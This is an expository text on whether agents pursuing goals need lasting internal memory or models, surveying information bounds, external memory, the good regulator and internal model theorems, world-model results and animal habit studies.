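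Agents with poor memory can sometimes compensate through their behaviour. In a maze from *More Than Irrational* (2025), an agent could look at an object in a side room and then had to find the matching object elsewhere. An agent with perfect memory looked and went straight to the match. One with a 40% chance of losing its memory learned to look for longer, and one with a 70% chance learned to go back and check. An agent with no memory skipped the room and guessed, since it could not have used what it saw there.

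If the corridor is wide and the robot can sense the walls, a reactive controller can succeed every time by following the wall on the indicated side and turning towards it at the junction. The robot's position then holds the bit, as it did for the evolved robots described earlier. Following the wall also corrects small deviations, which gives the bit a protection that the unreliable internal bit lacked.

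Researchers who want to test internal memory therefore have to block such solutions. In *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), the player sees the cue in a separate room, waits there, and is then transported to the centre of the maze, so it cannot record the cue in its position. *Explain My Surprise* reports a task without such a precaution. The agent was supposed to remember a column in a room full of acid, but a reactive agent learned to always keep the column in sight, even when walls blocked the view from many angles.

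### Where the information can be

A general bound applies to both the robot that stores a bit and the one that follows the wall. Let G be a goal that the agent learns only at the start. At step t, let M_t be the agent's internal state, E_t the state of the environment, including the agent's body, and A_t the agent's action. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that knowing one variable provides about the other.

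The derivation has three steps:

1. The weights are the same on every run, so they contain no information about which goal the agent received this time.
2. The agent's action depends on its internal state and its current observation, which comes from the environment. Any randomness in its choice is unrelated to the goal.
3. The goal can therefore affect the action only through M_t and E_t, and no processing step can add information about the goal that its inputs lack.

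This gives

I(G; A_t) ≤ I(G; M_t, E_t)

If a robot is equally likely to be told to turn left or right, and it always turns correctly, its turn carries 1 bit of information about the instruction. Its internal state and environment must therefore together hold at least 1 bit about the instruction just before the turn. A robot that turns correctly 90% of the time needs at least 0.53 bits, and one that guesses needs none.

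The same reasoning applies at every earlier moment after the arrow disappears. If nobody repeats the instruction, any information about it that reaches the junction must also have been present halfway down the corridor. But it could have been present in another form. For example, the robot might remember the arrow for the first ten seconds, move to the left-hand wall, and then forget the arrow.

The bound also shows how much the agent has to hold internally:

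I(G; M_t | E_t) ≥ I(G; A_t) − I(G; E_t)

The left-hand side is the information the internal state adds for someone who already knows the environment's state. If the robot drives down the middle, E_t contains nothing about the instruction, so the internal state has to supply the full bit. If the robot follows the indicated wall, E_t contains the bit, so the internal state doesn't need to supply any of it.

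Sometimes neither the controller nor the robot's position contains the goal on its own. Suppose the robot picks a side of the corridor at random, and its controller stores only whether this is the side the arrow indicated. The position and the stored bit together determine the correct turn. Because the side was random, a researcher who examined only one of them could not do better than chance at working out where the robot was going.

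E_t includes facts that the agent cannot sense, so an arrow painted on the robot's roof would count as information in the environment even if the robot could not see it. Replacing E_t with the agent's current observation gives a stricter bound. The bound also concerns information, which requires only a reliable correlation, so it shows that something must carry the goal but not that the carrier represents the goal in the sense used here.

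Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result for agents that perform well but not perfectly. They consider two environments that the agent cannot tell apart by looking. At some point, both present the same state, but the actions that are good in one are bad in the other. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must usually differ between them when it reaches that state. More exactly, the difference between the two distributions of memory states is at least

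1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ · γᵗ · gap)

for each environment. Here ε is how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance, ρ is the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the shared state, t is when it gets there, and "gap" is how much better the good actions are than the rest. With ε = 0.09, ρ = 1, γᵗ = 0.9 and a gap of 1, each η is 0.1 and the difference is at least 0.8. Someone who saw only the agent's memory could then identify the environment at least 90% of the time, if both were equally likely.

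The theorem assumes that every near-optimal policy takes the agent through the shared state. This assumption fails in a wide corridor, because a robot that follows the wall reaches the junction in a different position for each instruction.

Yamin and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated corridor with a fork. The goal was at the upper or lower end and always visible, but the "up" and "down" controls were swapped on half the runs. An agent that picked one control at the fork and kept using it would succeed half the time. The memoryless agent succeeded in only 19% of runs because it often hesitated at the fork or went back. Three agents with some memory of recent steps succeeded in 75% to 88% of runs.

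On the first visit to the fork, a probe could not decode from any agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped, because nothing in the corridor had revealed it. Once the agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time, but its accuracy stayed at 50% for the memoryless agent. The agents had to remember how their controls worked, which is part of a world model. The goal was visible throughout, so this experiment shows that an agent can need memory to reach a goal without needing to remember the goal.

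### How many internal states a task needs

To count the internal states a task requires, one can group the agent's possible histories by the behaviour they call for from then on. The agent has to distinguish between groups, but not between histories within a group. In the corridor, histories that began with a left arrow form one group and those that began with a right arrow form the other, so the agent needs one bit of memory however long the corridor is.

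Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, turn this idea into an exact measure of the memory needed to reproduce a given expert's behaviour. Two histories are compatible if they look the same now, call for the same action now, and still do so after any further events that could follow both. When the histories divide neatly into groups, the minimum memory at step t is

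H(Γ_t | O_t)

where Γ_t is the group, O_t is the current observation and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Because of the last condition for compatibility, an agent does not need to remember information that it will see again before using it. For example, if a sign just before the junction repeats the instruction, histories that began with different arrows are compatible in the corridor, so the robot needs no memory there.

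The amount of information an agent must remember can change during a task. In one task, a robot arm saw which of two sides to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in, and then had to wait. There were four combinations, so it had to remember two bits while it waited, even though its action during the wait was the same in every case. After the grasp, only the slot mattered, so it needed one bit. After the placement, it needed none. In one set of 32 trained networks, the measured memory was between 2.03 and 2.09 bits before the grasp and 1.00 bit afterwards.

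An agent doesn't necessarily need a large memory to act in a complicated world. In another task, the object had one of up to 512 hidden masses, which changed how the arm moved but not which actions were correct. The networks needed no memory while grasping the object and carried at most 0.10 bits of information. When a display showed one of 512 values but the correct actions depended only on which quarter of the range the value fell in, successful networks carried about 2 bits, although specifying the exact value would take 9.

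The same applies to long sequences of goals. In the Endless T-Maze of *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, each new cue replaces the last, so the agent needs to remember only one bit at a time, however many corridors there are.

Sometimes histories can be grouped into internal states in more than one way. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be told to turn left, turn right, or wait for an attendant who will meet it halfway and guide it from there. It can safely store "wait for the attendant" as either "left" or "right", because the attendant will arrive before the choice matters. But it must store "left" and "right" differently, because they require different turns at the same junction. Two internal states are therefore enough, and the robot must remember at least 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 for remembering all three instructions separately.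 Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is to find the best such assignment of histories to states, which they can solve only for small tasks or in special cases.

Other tasks have no finite optimal policy. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999) note that this can happen when an agent cannot observe the whole state. For example, the robot might hear a series of hints about which way to turn, each correct 60% of the time, until a bell rings at an unpredictable moment. It should turn the way most of the hints favoured. If "left" is ahead by five hints and the next six all favour "right", the robot should turn right, but if "left" is ahead by seven, it should still turn left. The robot must therefore distinguish a lead of five from a lead of seven. The same is true of larger leads, so there is no limit to the number it must distinguish. Meuleau and colleagues search instead for the best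 policy with a fixed number of internal states.

The number of bits an agent must carry forward depends on which behaviour it must reproduce. A robot that has to stay in the middle of the corridor needs one bit, but it needs none if it is free to follow a wall. Li and colleagues warn that a policy can store information in the agent's pose, so success with little measured memory doesn't show that the agent had little to carry. They also found that a measurement of one type of recurrent network gave 1.06 bits on the robot-arm task, which required 2, because the measurement missed parts of the network that carried the rest.

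A trained network may also hold more information than its task requires. Some networks in the study, trained to predict their own future actions, still carried more than 2 bits after the grasp, though 1 was enough. Part of the excess was about the starting position. Finding information inside an agent therefore does not show that the task required it.

Training does not always produce memory, even when a task requires it. In a standard memory test with a delay of 100 steps, none of the 32 networks that had to carry two or three bits met the researchers' criterion.

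### A key and a door

Many goals require an agent to take steps in order. Suppose a robot starts at a locked door at one end of a row of five cells. It has to fetch a key from the other end and come back to open the door, which takes at least eight moves. The robot can always see which cell it is in.

If the robot can also see whether it is carrying the key, a reactive policy is enough. The robot moves away from the door until it has the key, then moves towards the door. It doesn't need to keep a plan in memory, because it can tell from what it sees which step comes next.

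If the key drops into a closed compartment that the robot cannot see, the three middle cells look the same on both legs of the journey but call for opposite moves, so a deterministic reactive robot can never finish. Without memory, the best strategy is to choose a direction at random in those cells, which takes 32 moves on average. One internal bit, set when the robot picks up the key, brings the number of moves back down to eight.

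That bit records the robot's progress. The goal of opening the door never changes, so it can stay in the weights. The robot would also have to remember the goal if it received different instructions on each run. Suppose someone tells it at the start which of two keys to fetch and which of two doors to open, with nothing to remind it later. Before it picks up a key, it has to distinguish four combinations. Afterwards, only the choice of door matters, which leaves two possibilities.

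The robot needs more memory to pursue its goal when it cannot see its progress. If it can see whether it has a key, it can reuse the same internal states on both legs, so four states, or two binary units, are enough. Otherwise, it may be in any of six situations when it passes through the middle cells, so it needs six states, which require three binary units.

### Memory outside the agent

The extra bit can be outside the controller. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave a reactive learner a bit that it could set or clear as an action and read as part of its observations. With enough such bits, they note, the best reactive policy makes the whole system behave optimally. They compare this to writing a shopping list or leaving a book by the door so you don't forget it.

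In one of their test problems, which has the same structure as the key and the door, a cart has to drive to a loading point and back without seeing whether it is loaded. With one external bit and five locations, most runs of both learning methods reached the shortest solution of nine steps, presumably eight moves and one change to the bit. They then added a second loading point where the cart was punished for loading. One method still came close to the best policy, while the other assigned the punishment to every action on the way and did not come close reliably.

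In this experiment, the learner had to discover how to use its external memory, but the experimenters provided a bit that kept its value until the learner changed it.

Martin and colleagues go further by treating ordinary features of the environment as memory. If the robot draws a chalk line only after seeing a left arrow, the line is an artifact in their sense, because seeing it guarantees that the robot saw that arrow. Their theorem that an artifact makes part of the history redundant has a short proof. Let H be the history, H′ the same history without the earlier observation o′, and O the next observation. Then

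I(O; H) = I(O; H′) + I(O; o′ | H′)

The artifact is still in H′ and determines o′, so the last term is zero and removing o′ loses no information. This works only if the artifact determines both what the earlier observation was and when it happened. For example, a folded page guarantees that the reader once saw it unfolded, but it may not show on which day.

Martin and colleagues say that an agent externalises memory if agents of the same design need more capacity to do as well once the artifacts are gone. In their grid experiments, the agents earned one point each time they reached the goal, so their totals show how often they got there:

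| What the agent could see | Weights per action | Average times the goal was reached |
|---|---|---|
| No path | 16 | 184 |
| Shortest path | 16 | 6,467 |
| No path | 64 | 1,921 |
| No path | 256 | 6,842 |
| A random path | 256 | 8,292 |
| Landmarks | 256 | 7,657 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 256 | 7,599 |
| No path | 400 | 6,434 |

Martin and colleagues estimate the externalised memory at up to 48 weights per action, the difference between 64 weights without the shortest path and 16 with it.

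However, weights are a different kind of memory from the bit in the corridor, which has to change whenever the instruction does. The agents chose each action from their current observation alone, so they carried no internal state between steps, with or without a path. This worked because the goal never moved and each cell had its own faint pattern. The task was therefore close to the fully visible maze with a fixed exit, where a reactive policy is enough.

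Agents with 256 weights did about as well with landmarks as with their own trail, even though landmarks record nothing about what the agent has done. Both may therefore help mainly by making places easier to tell apart, which would be another explanation for some of the benefit.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have long disputed whether such aids belong to the agent. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and sets off. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

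"The Extended Mind" doesn't count every written note as one of a person's beliefs. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can easily get at its contents, and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the information in the past, though the paper presents this condition as less certain.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a close causal connection to a cognitive system does not make something part of it. Otto may need his notebook to get to the museum, but he also needs his shoes, which are not part of his mind. They also argue that genuine mental states have content of their own, while marks on paper mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them. Clark and Chalmers's supporters can reply that the notebook, unlike the shoes, stores the address. The objection about content is harder to settle, because it depends on a theory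 of how brain states get their meaning.

Martin and colleagues apply requirements that philosophers have proposed for external memory. The memory must be useful for making decisions, it must be changeable, and some process must select what is relevant. Other researchers have used these requirements to argue that the trails slime moulds leave are a form of memory. Martin and colleagues say that the fading trail in the grid experiment meets the requirements. The fixed paths do not, because they cannot change, but they still helped, so the requirements may need refining, they suggest.

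For the information bound, the dispute only affects whether the notebook counts towards M_t or E_t. Otto needs the same total either way, and he loses the address if someone steals the notebook. But the dispute matters for the claim that a persistent goal needs a lasting inner state. If anything that reliably carries the goal counts as part of the agent, then Otto's notebook is an inner state, and perhaps the chalk line on the corridor wall is too. The claim would then be true of almost every agent that keeps a changing goal, but only because of how its defenders had defined the agent. For the claim to be substantial, they have to specify what counts as inside the agent before looking for where the goal is stored.

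## Theorems that infer internal models from competent behaviour

The information bound shows only that if a robot turns the right way at the end of a long blank corridor, either the robot or its surroundings must have carried the instruction. Other theorems are meant to support the stronger conclusion that an agent which does well enough at a task must contain a model. They do not settle whether pursuing a goal requires an internal representation, because "model" means something different in almost every one of them, and their results usually concern the agent's surroundings rather than its goal.

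### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in a system, where the event and the response together determine an outcome. They counted regulation as successful if the outcomes were as predictable as possible, which they measured by entropy:

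H(Z) = −Σ p(z)·log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Suppose a draught pushes the corridor robot left or right with equal probability, and the robot steers left or right. If it always steers against the draught, it always goes straight and the entropy is 0. If it always steers right, it goes straight half the time and veers right half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. If it steers at random, the entropy is 1.5 bits.

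According to the theorem, the simplest of the most successful regulators gives exactly one response to each event. If a regulator sometimes gives two responses to the same event, and these lead to different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by using the response with the more common outcome more often. It is therefore not one of the most successful regulators. Any responses that a most successful regulator gives to the same event must lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them and remain as successful.

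Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns a response to each event, a model of the system. They conclude that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

The proof does not support such a broad conclusion, or the paper's title. Conant and Ashby accept that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". Their notion of a model is also very weak. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, a regulator that gives the same response to every event would qualify. If the robot ran on rails, for example, always steering right would count as a model of the draught. Low entropy also does not mean that the regulator achieves anything desirable, since a robot that always hits the left-hand wall has perfectly predictable outcomes.

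### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) calls the original paper's title and abstract "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. One of his objections is that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to reconstruct it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes a different restriction by allowing chance to affect the outcome even when the event and the response are fixed.

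Wentworth's own version gives the agent information in two rounds. The first tells it something about the state of the world, and it stores some of this. The second determines which task it faces, and it then acts on what it stored and what it has just learned. The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent makes the best possible decisions.
- It has to keep information from the first round until it acts.
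- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The possible tasks are varied enough. Whenever two sets of first-round information justify different probabilities for the state of the world, at least one task has a different best response.

Under these conditions, the agent's stored state corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities that the first round justifies. If two pieces of information justify the same probabilities, the best responses are the same for every task, so storing them differently would waste memory. If they justify different probabilities, some task requires different responses, so the agent must store them differently.

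Suppose a robot glimpses someone leaving a parcel in one of two rooms. If its only possible task is to fetch the parcel, it just has to remember which room is more likely. But suppose it may also be able to pay an attendant to tell it where the parcel is. Whether paying is worthwhile depends on how sure the robot is, so if the fee can vary, the robot also has to remember how confident it is.

This theorem does support a conclusion about internal state, but that state is a record of the world, and the task arrives only at the end. The requirement to store as little as possible is also demanding, since some of the trained networks that Li and colleagues studied stored more information than they needed.

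### Cancelling a steady pull

*The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976) gives a more exact result. Roughly, a controller that keeps an error at zero despite a certain class of outside signals must contain something that can generate those signals. The signals may be disturbances to cancel or targets to follow.

The simplest case is a constant disturbance. Recall the robot that turns towards a lamp at a rate proportional to its heading error e, with k = 0.5 per second. Suppose a bent wheel now turns it by d = 2 degrees per second in one direction:

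de/dt = −k·e + d

The error stops changing when k·e = d, which leaves the robot permanently 4 degrees off course. Making it respond ten times as sharply would cut the error to 0.4 degrees, but no increase would eliminate it. Watt's governor has the same weakness. A heavier load needs a wider throttle opening, which the linkage provides only if the arms hang lower, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed.

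*Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) gives the standard remedy, which is to add an integrator, a component that accumulates the error over time. Let z be the accumulated quantity and c a positive constant:

de/dt = −k·e − z + d

dz/dt = c·e

While any error remains, z keeps changing. The system comes to rest only when e = 0 and z = d, so z must end up at 2 degrees per second, the amount needed to cancel the pull. The sensors then detect no error, but the wheel is still bent, so the correction has to come from something stored.

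The stored number, z, is an internal state that represents the pull, because the robot's steering uses it to offset the pull. When the lamp goes out, both sensors read zero, but z stays at 2 and the robot keeps its heading. Without z, the wheel would turn the robot to face the opposite direction in 90 seconds.

But z does not represent the robot's goal. The aim of keeping the error at zero is built into the wiring, and the sensors supply the lamp's direction. If the wheel were sound and the lamp circled the robot at 2 degrees per second, the equations would be the same, and z would represent how fast the lamp was moving. Even then, the robot would need to sense the lamp to correct its errors.

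An internal model in this sense can change over time. If the floor rocked the robot from side to side at a fixed rhythm, the controller would need an oscillator with the same rhythm. The oscillator's state would change continuously but its role would stay the same, which fits the looser meaning of "stable".

### What the internal model principle assumes

In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), Wonham divides the principle into two claims. The first is that a controller must contain an internal model if it receives feedback about the error and regulates perfectly. The second is that if regulation remains perfect when details of the system change, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model. The proof of the first claim also assumes that the whole system settles down from any starting point and that different outside signals affect the controller's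 state differently.

A theorem that infers an internal model from successful regulation needs a condition that excludes systems that regulate without one. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, notes that a system whose output is zero whatever happens regulates perfectly but contains no model. A robot on rails is an example. Wonham and Francis excluded such systems by requiring the controller to keep working when the equipment it controls changes. Sontag instead requires that sudden changes in the outside signal show up in the output before the system adapts to them.

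Sontag applies this to the bacterium *E. coli*. When the concentration of a chemical around it rises to a new constant level, its receptor activity changes and then returns to normal. In the model Sontag analyses, the combined concentration of bound and unbound receptors changes at a rate equal to the gap between normal and actual activity. That total is therefore an integrator, although neither concentration is one on its own. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) mentions another system that adapts perfectly although its equations do not have this form, so researchers may have to rewrite a system's equations to find its internal model.

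Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, define a model as a system whose states are a simplified version of another system's states and change in step with them. This definition allows trivial models, such as a copy of one part of the world that has no connection with the rest. They also show that an internal model of this kind corresponds to a very limited form of reasoning from evidence, in which beliefs change over time but observations never affect them, as when someone follows the phases of the moon from memory without ever looking up.

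### Reading beliefs into a regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that applies to every good regulator, but they change what it means to have a model. An observer first chooses a "good set" of combined states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set of states, R, that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent with the rule

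ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states y that can occur together with x in R. These beliefs update consistently because the system never leaves R. If the environment's state was among those the agent believed possible, then after the agent acts and receives a new sensor reading, the new state is among those it now believes possible.

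Suppose one corridor robot stores the instruction as a bit. If the bit is set to "left", the observer can attribute to the robot the belief that the left-hand passage is the correct one. A second robot stores only its latest sensor reading and follows the wall on the indicated side. When it senses a wall close on its left, the observer can attribute to it the belief that it is beside the left-hand wall and should turn left. The observer can therefore attribute a belief about the correct passage to both robots, although only the first stores the instruction.

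The attributed beliefs may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can interpret it as believing that the environment is somewhere in R, but this belief never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one is at the other extreme, and the attributed beliefs would reflect what the detective had learned. Many simple robots fall in between.

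The result also depends on where the observer draws the boundary around the agent, what they count as success, and which set R they use. Virgo and colleagues compare this to Dennett's intentional stance. Because the observer supplies the goal by choosing the good set, the theorem cannot show that the agent represents that goal.

### Working out what an agent knows from its choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a more specific result on what an agent must know about the effects of its actions if it can achieve many different goals. They assume the environment is a finite Markov decision process without set rewards, in which the agent can always see the state and eventually get from any state to any other.

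A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then the charging point, or a choice between alternatives. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent need not be perfect, but its chance of success can fall short of the best possible agent's by at most a fraction δ, called its failure rate. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

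An agent's choice between alternative ways to achieve a goal reveals what it knows about probabilities. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 each time a robot pushes it, then closes again. The robot's goal is to push the door ten times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times. It must commit to one of these alternatives with its first action.

With r = 6, the door has a 35% chance of opening at most six times, so a perfect agent chooses "more than six". With r = 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so it chooses "at most seven". An observer who sees the agent switch at seven can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range.

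Richens and colleagues turn this method into a general procedure for estimating the probability P that an action in one state leads to another. If the agent can handle goals with up to n sub-goals, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the right-hand side is √(0.5/50), so the error is at most 0.1. If the failure rate δ is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.14. A limit of 0.01 with no failures would require an agent that can handle goals with 5,001 sub-goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. With P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0, the limit is about 0.02, which is twice the probability.

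One experiment used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee about them. A simpler version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the conclusion fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. If an agent always has to achieve its goal with its next action, even perfect choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities. Suppose one lever opens a gate 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. The agent picks the first lever, but it would do the same if the figures were 20% and 10%.

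### What the world-model theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as a reply to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour does not need explicit models. The reply is strong for agents that can achieve many goals over many steps, but it does not apply to a robot that only collects drink cans, because such a robot may be unable to pursue other goals.

The theorem also does not show that the agent stores its goal. The agent's policy is goal-conditioned, meaning that it receives the goal as an input with each observation, so erasing every trace of the goal from its internal activity between steps would do no harm. The procedure depends on the goal being an input, since it works by giving the agent different goals and comparing its choices.

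The world model can also be in the agent's fixed weights. The policy receives the history of states and actions too, so the theorem does not address how an agent remembers which sub-goals it has completed. Richens and colleagues stress that they proved the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and cannot see the whole state. For random agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between two exclusive alternatives could achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent that can handle 101 sub-goals, it limits the error to about 0.11, compared with 0.07 in the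 original theorem.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not choose at random. An observer could ask the robot to make the door either open on a single push or stay shut three times in a row. If the robot is a perfect agent and chooses the second, the door must open with probability below about 0.32. Two-option questions like this give an estimate that improves faster as the goals get longer.

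Surprisingly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same. This is because the goals refer to the true states, and there is no penalty for being slow. After choosing an alternative, the agent can move at random until it happens to have made enough attempts, without ever recognising that it has succeeded. It has to know the probabilities to make the first choice, but it needs no record of what it sees afterwards. The extension therefore does not show that agents need memory when they cannot see the whole state. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, the agent might not need to know about the hidden world at all.

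### What memory has to distinguish

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) addresses memory directly. The agent bets on what it will observe if it carries out a particular sequence of actions. Its regret on a bet is the proportion by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance. The theorem requires only low average regret, so the agent can do badly on some bets, and its choices can be random.

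Suppose two doors look identical, but one opens on 90% of pushes and the other on 10%. A robot tries one of them, then later returns to that door and has to bet on whether it will open. If its memory is the same whichever door it tried, it must bet the same way on both, so on average it wins half the time. The best possible rate is 90%, so its average regret is at least 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.44.

Nayebi's general result covers pairs of histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets:

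average regret ≥ s · 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

Here γ is the minimum distance of the relevant probabilities from 50%, and s is the proportion of tests in which the agent's memory fails to distinguish two such histories. For the doors, γ is 0.4. If the robot's memory never distinguishes them, s is 1 and the formula gives 0.44 again. If its average regret is only 0.02, its memory can confuse them in at most 4.5% of tests.

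This result also has a consequence for tasks whose conditions switch between regimes. Suppose the same door is usually open during the day and locked at night, and the robot cannot see a clock or a window. The robot needs to bet differently in the two regimes, so its memory has to distinguish them. Nayebi concludes that mixed tasks favour persistent internal variables that track the current regime, and compares their function to that of emotions, without claiming that the agent feels anything. The mathematics requires the distinction only when a bet depends on it, so the distinction must be available throughout if such a bet could come at any moment.

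Betting well does not show that an agent knows exact probabilities. An agent should bet on the door opening whether the chance is 60% or 90%, and Nayebi proves that simple bets cannot generally distinguish such cases. Having the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with known odds can distinguish them. If the agent has no regret, an observer could use ten evenly spaced lotteries to recover the probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05.

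The main limitation is that tasks can't force an agent to make distinctions they don't test. If no bet ever depends on a door's colour, the robot can forget the colour and still have no regret. The tests also have to be informative. If nearly every door opens, a robot that always bets on "open" will do well without remembering anything about particular doors.

### Comparing the theorems

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it proves | What the conclusion concerns |
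|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The most predictable outcomes possible, a visible system state and no needless randomness | The regulator gives one response to each event | The policy |
| Wentworth | Perfect decisions, varied tasks and the least possible storage | What the agent stores matches the probabilities its information justifies | Internal state, as a record of the world |
| Wonham and Francis | Zero error, even when the controlled system changes | The controller can generate the outside signals itself | Internal state, as a copy of how those signals behave |
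| Virgo and colleagues | The system stays within a set the observer considers good | An observer can attribute consistent beliefs to the agent | An interpretation of the agent's state, as beliefs about the world |
| Richens and colleagues | Success at many multi-step goals in a fully visible world | The agent's choices reveal the effects of its actions | The policy, as a record of the world |
| Cifuentes | The same kind of success, with random choices or hidden states | The choices still reveal those effects, less precisely | The policy, as a record of the world |
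| Nayebi | Low average regret on informative bets | Memory distinguishes histories that call for opposite confident bets | Internal state, as a basis for prediction |

### Goals given once and then hidden

None of these theorems directly shows that an agent must store its goal, because in each one the goal is fixed in advance, supplied as an input or chosen by an observer. Some of them can still apply to the corridor if the instruction is treated as a hidden fact about the world. The robot then learns at the start which passage earns the reward and cannot see that information again.

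In Wentworth's version, the arrow is the first round of information and the junction is the second. If the best turn depends on the arrow, the stored state must differ between "left" and "right". Nayebi's theorem gives a similar result if the robot could later observe whether it had turned correctly, for example because a light comes on in the correct passage. The two arrows then lead to opposite predictions about what will happen after a left turn. If the junction looks the same in both cases, the robot needs different memory states to achieve low regret.

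This supports the claim that hidden goals need an inner state, but an agent can sometimes avoid keeping one. A robot that follows the indicated wall has a different view in each case, so Nayebi's condition does not apply. Nayebi also defines memory as any summary of the agent's history that determines its choices. An agent that reread a complete record of its observations before every action could recompute that summary each time instead of keeping it between steps.

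Even when the agent carries the distinction internally, the theorems generally require it to be stable only in the looser sense, so the state that carries it may change during the task. Nayebi proves that two agents' memories must match, apart from relabelling, if neither makes unnecessary distinctions. But an agent with low regret can still make unnecessary distinctions, including between earlier and later stages of the same task.

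The theorems also leave open exactly what the stored state represents. A robot that faces only one junction could store "turn left" and forget why. If the left-hand passage is sometimes blocked and the robot has to reach it by another route, the robot must also remember the destination. But if the charging point is always in the left-hand passage, no test distinguishes an instruction to go left from an instruction to go to the charging point, and a robot with zero regret could store both the same way.

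## Whether the same inner state must last: evidence from animals

Researchers can record an animal's brain activity while it waits to act and check whether one pattern lasts as long as the goal does. But first they need to know that the animal is acting for an outcome. A rat that presses a lever that delivers food may want the food, or it may press out of habit when it is in that box.

### Acting for an outcome or from habit

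Outcome devaluation, a test that Okasha credits to Anthony Dickinson, separates these cases. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the standard design. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then give one group pellets together with an injection that makes the rats sick, so they come to dislike the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but on separate days. Finally, both groups can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive.

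The pellets must be withheld because otherwise a rat could learn at the lever that pressing now produced something unpleasant. Without them, it can press less only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. If the sickened rats press less than the controls, a representation of the outcome was guiding them. If they press just as much, even though they would refuse a pellet, they are pressing from habit.

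Behaviour that looks aimed at food can fail such tests. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecked at a visual signal for food after the experimenters arranged for each peck to cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, which restarted the pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Heyes and Dickinson argue that the pecking was irrational, because getting food by not pecking made the bird peck again.

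A negative result is less conclusive. Switching rats from hunger to thirst changes how they work for sugar solution only if they have already drunk it while thirsty. A researcher who did not know this could mistake a goal-directed action for a habit.

Long training often turns an action into a habit. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink, with either two or seven days on the final reward schedule. Before the test, the mice drank freely of either that flavour or another one. Mice with two days on the final schedule pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, while those with seven days pressed about equally after either flavour. When the researchers inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that supports habits, mice with long training became sensitive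 to the drink's value again.

Those mice must have kept their knowledge of the outcome even while that knowledge did not control their pressing. Bouton similarly concludes that habit learning suppresses goal-direction without erasing it. An animal can therefore have information about an outcome without using it to guide its current behavior.

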